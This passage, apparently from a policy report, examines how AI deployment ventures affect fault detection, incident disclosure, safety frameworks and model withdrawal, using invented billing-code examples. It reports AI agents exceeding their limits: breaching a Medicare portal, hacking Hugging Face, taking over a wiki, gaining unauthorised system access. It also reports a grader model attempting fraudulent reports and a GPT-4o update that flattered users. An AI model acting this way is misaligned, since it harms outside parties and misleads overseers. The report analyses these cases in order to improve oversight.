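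According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also discusses Fable's retention problem on page 49 of its prospectus. The passage is probably one of the risk factors, which begin on page 26 and warn investors of what could hurt the business. Mowshowitz lists the problem among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor, but doesn't estimate how much revenue it cost. Anthropic kept the rule for about three months even though it expected to lose business over it, which suggests that it considered the records valuable for safety.

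The records may be of little help to rejected borrowers or to insurers overcharged by a medical coding system. Anthropic's new checks look for stolen logins and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, so they would not catch a claim with the wrong billing code. Thirty days is also a short time to notice an ordinary fault. If an insurer questions a set of claims three months after payment, the developer will normally have deleted its copies, and only the practices' own records can show whether the codes changed when the model did.

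### Access through a cloud company

When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, what Anthropic can see may depend on the cloud company's settings. AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 from customers that hadn't turned on a setting that shared data with the model's provider. This requirement implies that customers could use at least some other models on AWS without sharing data. For those models, Anthropic may see less of a cloud customer's activity than of a direct customer's.

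The choice of cloud matters less for the Fable models, because Anthropic applies the same retention rules wherever it offers the models. A bank can't avoid the 30-day retention period by buying from AWS. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank's records would stay in its existing cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and the cloud company would bill it for the storage.

Buying through a cloud provider adds a party to any investigation. Suppose a physician group buys Claude through AWS and Ode builds its coding system. The records are in the group's AWS account, Anthropic's software examines them, and Ode's engineers know why the system works as it does. If the software flags something at night, the group gets the alert, though its staff may understand it least. Ode will learn of it only if someone at the group tells it or the contract gives Ode its own access.

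Access to zero retention also depends on who runs the finished system. The temporary option covers a customer's "own internal business applications", so a coding system in the group's own account could qualify. If Ode instead hosted one system for many clients, it would probably need separate terms from Anthropic to offer them zero retention.

### What OpenAI's incidents show about delay

OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents are the best public evidence of how quickly a developer notices a problem and tells the people affected. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models acted without authorisation. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer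 systems.

No published source links any of these cases to DeployCo, Ode or their customers. The models were mostly in training or testing at the developer, and DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in July. The cases are therefore evidence about a developer's detection and reporting, not about the quality of a venture's work.

The Australian case has the clearest timeline. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The table shows delays calculated from the date of the public announcement and from documents presented to parliament, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

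| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff read its email, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials |

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It may have found the breach somewhat earlier, which would make the first period shorter and the second longer. Either way, 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.

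Its email then went to an address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed. OpenAI's review had also found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

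OpenAI could find the breach after 54 days because it still had the records of its own test runs. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under the default terms, OpenAI would normally have deleted the logs around 19 July, more than three weeks before it recorded the breach. It keeps logs longer if it already suspects a problem, but it apparently had no suspicions here. A late review of customers' agents would have to rely on records the customers had kept.

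In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face or its advisers seem to have detected the problem before OpenAI did.

In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) wrote that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI regarded the episode as more of a research finding than a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki's owner might reasonably have considered it a security incident. Better monitoring would not have shortened the delay, because staff already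 knew and the company had not decided that anyone outside needed to know.

A venture could lengthen such delays by adding a company between the developer and the people affected. The nearest public comparison is Irregular, a firm that tests the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models. In one test, a model gained access to an outside website because of a mistake in the test setup. OpenAI says that Irregular investigated, paused the tests and told it the results, and that the affected outsiders were notified. Irregular also told other developers about related incidents. An intermediary can thus spread a warning further than a single developer would. However, Irregular's commercial position differs from a venture's, because its clients pay it to find problems and DeployCo's customers pay for a system that works.

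### What staff on site can add

Engineers on site notice faults in the daily work and hear complaints that never reach a log, such as a receptionist's remark that three patients have called about the same odd charge. The developer's software would treat the billing claim for each of those patients as routine work. Having engineers on site could therefore fill much of the gap shown in the last two rows of the first table, at least until the venture hands over the system and they leave.

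But if an engineer reports what she has seen, her employer may lose the customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract will bring a venture another $2 million in profit, and that reporting a fault carries a 30% chance of losing it. Reporting then costs the venture $600,000 on average. If the venture stays silent and someone else finds the fault, it loses the contract and pays $3 million in compensation, a total loss of $5 million. Silence is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 12%. An outsider with access to the logs would raise that chance, which could make reporting the better choice even for a venture that cared only about money.

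The engineer may see the decision differently from her employer, because she has to face an angry client this week, while the company would pay any compensation in some later year. Her manager may ask her to fix the fault quietly. That would protect future patients, but the insurers would not learn that they had overpaid, and other customers with the same system would not learn of the fault.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that openness costs less than managers fear. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and that legal costs also fell. Claims were declining elsewhere in Michigan during part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop.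 The findings also may not carry over to business customers, who can switch suppliers more easily than an angry patient can switch hospitals.

### Duties a contract could set

A customer could require the venture to name one person who receives reports of faults and must pass them on to the developer, the customer and anyone harmed. The customer would also name its own contact. In the Medicare case, a named contact might have cut most of the 36 hours that the email waited and some of the days before senior officials heard. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

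The reporting officer needs protection from the sales side. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously. It dates from January, four months before DeployCo's launch, and covers "OpenAI Personnel". DeployCo could tell its engineers in writing that the policy covers them, including any who join from Tomoro or Northslope. A nurse or billing clerk who works for the customer would need a separate way to report concerns.

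Deadlines help once somebody knows about a fault. In September, OpenAI adopted a voluntary procedure under which any employee can flag a case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. A breach like the one in Australia would probably fall into this last group, so the contract should set a separate, shorter deadline for telling the affected party privately, regardless of when the public announcement comes.

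The new procedure may already have sped up disclosure. In a case from 6 October, an automated grader, a model that OpenAI uses to mark other models' work, tried to submit fraudulent reports. OpenAI had listed the case on its disclosure page by 16 October, whereas the June cases took months to appear there. This is a single case without an obvious outside victim. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring in the meantime, which may have contributed more to the faster disclosure than the deadline did.

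Most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities. If the same limit had applied to telling Australia, it would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the company became aware. To shorten that period, a contract has to require someone to check for problems. At the physician group, for example, the venture and the practices could examine 200 randomly chosen claims every month and after every change of model. If the system gave a wrong code in 3% of claims, each sample would almost certainly include at least one error.

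An outside assessor would need the system's own records to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing incident reports rely too much on public information and omit sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history, that can explain why it acted as it did. If the customer controls storage, the practices can open their records to an assessor without asking Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer may still hold some of the material, such as the model's full reasoning, so the contract should oblige the venture to request it.

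The practices would also have to keep the records for longer than 30 days. If an insurer can dispute a claim for a year, and the practices delete everything after a month, neither the assessor nor the venture's engineers will be able to tell whether the model, the connection to the billing software or a clerk was at fault. The practices could keep everything for six months and after that only a random sample, the disputed claims and a note of which model version handled each one. Long storage increases the damage if someone steals the records, and a law firm might reasonably choose a shorter period than a hospital.

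## Release decisions, early access and the power to withdraw a model

If the records show that the model itself caused the wrong billing codes, the venture's engineers can work around the fault but can't remove it. Only the developer can correct, restrict or withdraw the model, and its decision affects every other firm that uses the same version.

### What a safety framework covers

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, their own policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards those abilities require. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025.

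Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of that kind. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important work and those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with High and Critical levels for each. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

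*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) applies these levels to Astra, then an unreleased model. After tests in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

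A coding system that overcharges insurers by 3% would not meet any of these thresholds. Anthropic leaves such concerns to its usage policy and other work. For most faults in a venture's systems, withdrawing a model is therefore an ordinary business decision that does not require the framework's reports and reviews.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger competitors' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

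Both developers' policies let them respond to competition. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain conditions, such as when it has a clear lead. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

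Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model probably had not met the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's older July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Engineers at Ode who design systems for the next Claude models should therefore allow for late or restricted releases.

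### Ventures in the frameworks

Anthropic's policy does not mention affiliates, joint ventures or systems built for a particular customer. The closest provision is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to review major contracts, including "deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. The agreements that set up Ode look like partnerships of this kind, so the officer may have reviewed them, but that would be very different from approving each system that Ode installs.

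The sabotage threshold could later matter to some of Ode's customers. Anthropic expects it to apply mostly to AI systems inside AI companies for now, but perhaps eventually to systems in government and other high-stakes settings, such as a bank that gave Claude broad control over its payments. Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of the policy is for Anthropic's staff, so it would cover the Anthropic engineers on Ode's team but apparently not Ode's own employees.

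OpenAI wrote its framework 13 months before it launched DeployCo. The framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of its thresholds, and a significant change in the conditions an existing model runs under can count as an update. A DeployCo team might therefore trigger a review by connecting a model to a power company's controls, but would not by connecting the same model to billing software. In May 2026, 17 days after launching DeployCo, OpenAI announced an additional Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incident response and OpenAI's duties under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement did not mention DeployCo.

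### Early access

At the launch, OpenAI promised that DeployCo's engineers would be able to "build for where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed", so that customers could get ahead of competitors. It did not say whether the engineers would use unreleased models.

OpenAI may have made its investors a related offer. In March, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the private equity firms would get early access to OpenAI's "enterprise tools" (*OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*). These tools might include new models, or only products such as Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building agents. Sources also told Reuters that the four lead investors would have board seats and some influence over how their portfolio companies used the technology. This is better support for the similar claims by crypto.news, though the deal was not yet final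 in March.

Knowing a developer's plans, trying out a test version and running an unreleased model in a live business carry different risks. An engineer who hears that the next model will read scanned records reliably can plan for that in her design. OpenAI's alliance partners, such as BCG and Accenture, also get such advance knowledge. Its main risks are that the feature arrives late and that somebody trades on the information.

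*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Anyone at Ode or its investors who had heard the news a week earlier could have profited by trading on it, which securities law generally forbids. People who know a developer's plans therefore need trading restrictions as well as a duty of confidentiality. Because releases can be delayed, the systems they build also have to work on a model that is already available.

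A test version calls for other precautions, because the developer may not yet know everything the model can do. The developer should test for dangerous abilities before anyone outside gets access, limit access to named engineers and record what they do. The engineers can learn most of what they need from invented records, in a system that cannot send a bill or change a patient's file. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover models it has deployed publicly and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It is unclear how its policy would treat a test version used by an Ode engineer at a customer's office, because that version is not public and may not count as internal.

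Live use should wait for the developer's formal release decision because it affects patients and borrowers who never agreed to take part in a trial. The customer also needs its own tests, people to check the output, and an older system to go back to. Some releases begin with a few organisations. In mid-2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A venture might instead be tempted to start with companies its investors own, since they are the easiest to persuade, but being owned by an investor such as Blackstone does not make a company better at noticing faults.

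### When customers come to depend on a model

Suppose a physician group had 20 billing clerks when it adopted an AI coding system and has eight two years later. Nobody has coded a full day's claims by hand for a year, and the group's budget assumes the savings. If the developer withdraws the model because of a fault, the group can't send out most of its bills. Its managers and its private equity owner will ask the venture to keep the system running. The venture may have promised them savings, and OpenAI has reportedly guaranteed a return to DeployCo's investors. The developer will therefore hear from many people who want it to delay the withdrawal, and from few of the patients and insurers the fault harms.

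Customers may depend more on the system around a model than on the particular model, contrary to what the argument assumes, since developers regularly retire old models and expect customers to move to new ones. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A group that changes models every year has practised most of the steps in replacing one, although it would have much less than 60 days if a model had a dangerous fault.

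Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams examined how to respond to such faults in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They wrote that a developer can shut a model down, but can also block certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off some of its abilities or forbid particular uses. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, prepare a team and a plan, and get customers to accept in advance that the developer may take these steps. A hospital that has signed such a clause is more likely to have kept some clerks who can code by hand.

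### Withdrawals so far

Developers have found it fairly easy to withdraw a faulty version when they had a good one to replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. That August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, but so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Neither case involved a business that had reorganised its staff around the model, so a venture's customers could resist more strongly.

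The largest withdrawal of 2026 resulted from a US government order. On 12 June, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the related, more tightly controlled Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

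Customers had had only three days to become dependent on the models (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic's older models kept working. Even so, by 15 June about 100 cybersecurity leaders were demanding a reversal. They argued that the ban took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). A withdrawal can therefore reduce safety in some ways, and some of the pressure to reverse one may be justified.

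Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and that Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Fable 5 now had extra safeguards, including a fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8, for requests that triggered security controls. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A venture's engineers would have had to test customers' systems again, because a different model now answered some requests.

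Since Anthropic considered the order disproportionate, the episode offers little evidence about whether a developer would withdraw a profitable model on its own initiative.

### A fault at 200 firms

In this invented case, 200 physician groups use the same model to code their claims. The developer discovers that the model sometimes copies a diagnosis from one patient's file into another's, and needs 30 days to correct the fault. Until then, the fault does $5,000 of harm a day at each group, mostly to patients and insurers. Coding everything by hand would cost each group an extra $4,000 a day. A reduced version of the model would prevent 90% of the harm by leaving long files, which are a fifth of the work, to the clerks. A rival's model does not have the fault, but switching to it would take ten days of testing and cost each group $20,000. The developer earns $500 a day from each group.

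| Response, with 30-day costs in $ million | Harm | Extra work and tests | Total | Developer's lost fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Withdraw it until the correction is ready | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Offer only the reduced version | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Withdraw it, then switch after ten days | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Use the reduced version for ten days, then switch | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |

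The total excludes the lost fees because the customers save what the developer loses. A developer that considered only its fees would keep the model running or, if it had to act, choose the reduced version, which costs the groups and their patients only a little more than the best response. If the replacement were one of the developer's own older models at the same price, the best response would cost the developer only $0.2 million. Its interests are therefore much closer to its customers' when it has a sound older model to offer.

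If the fault did more than $32,000 of harm a day at each group, the 10% of that harm remaining under the reduced version would exceed the cost of the clerks' extra work, and the groups should turn the system off completely while they test the replacement.

Now suppose the groups have dismissed so many clerks that coding by hand costs $12,000 a day instead of $4,000. Withdrawing the model for 30 days would cost $72 million, and leaving the fault alone would still cost $30 million. If those were the only choices, even a developer with no commercial interest would have a good reason to keep the model running. So besides creating commercial pressure, dependence makes full withdrawal a worse choice for customers who have not kept the means to work without the model. Using the reduced version and then switching would still cost $9.8 million.

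### Whether closer ties speed up corrections

DeployCo and Ode could perhaps make such a switch faster than a more distant supplier. Their engineers know which customers use long files, where each system sends its output and whom to call. They may also have kept the test cases from the original installation. If this cut testing from ten days to four, the cost for the groups with few clerks would fall from $9.8 million to $6.3 million. An ordinary customer might get only an email from the developer and have to work out itself whether the fault affected its work.

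The venture could run short of engineers, however. If each of 200 groups needed two engineers for ten working days, a venture with 400 engineers would have to stop every other project for that time. Members of a partner network would hear about the fault later, but they could share the work among many more firms.

The venture can prepare by keeping the previous model version ready for each customer. Its engineers have already tested that version, so this should take much less work than preparing a rival's model, provided the developer keeps the old version available. The old version won't help if it has the same fault as the new one. In that case, a hospital would need either a rival's model, which Ode is willing to use in some circumstances, or enough clerks to handle the urgent claims.

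The ventures' records of how they corrected faults would be good evidence of whether closer ties help. If DeployCo's customers usually learned of a fault and switched to a sound model sooner than similar firms that bought directly from OpenAI, the ties would be improving safety. If DeployCo's customers learned of the fault sooner but kept the faulty model longer, dependence or sales pressure would be a likely explanation.

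### Who could overrule commercial pressure

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and would not slow its own progress unless the whole industry did. The November delay partly contradicts his prediction, but it was not a severe test. It has lasted only six weeks so far, took no existing service away from customers, and was followed by a rise in the share price.

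If Amodei resisted a costly withdrawal, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have some power to intervene, because the directors it elects hold a majority on the board, which can normally replace the chief executive. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and the founders' special share doesn't give them a vote on the Trust's directors. But Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

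As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could therefore accept a loss to protect patients. They could also withdraw a version of Claude that Ode uses, but that power would not give them authority over Ode's own engineers.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices at OpenAI and its controlled affiliates, and can halt the release of a model or system even if it is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. DeployCo is a controlled affiliate, so the committee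 has a clearer way to oversee it than the Trust has to oversee Ode. It is less clear whether the power to halt a release covers a system already running, or whether wrong diagnoses in billing files would count as a safety issue.

The trustees and the committee are also unlikely to hear of such a fault unless somebody tells them. The developers could require their ventures to report any fault that affected more than, say, 20 customers, with an estimate of the harm and the cost of each possible response. For the 200 physician groups, the committee or the trustees would then see that using the reduced version and switching would cost $6.6 million in total, compared with $30 million for leaving the model alone.
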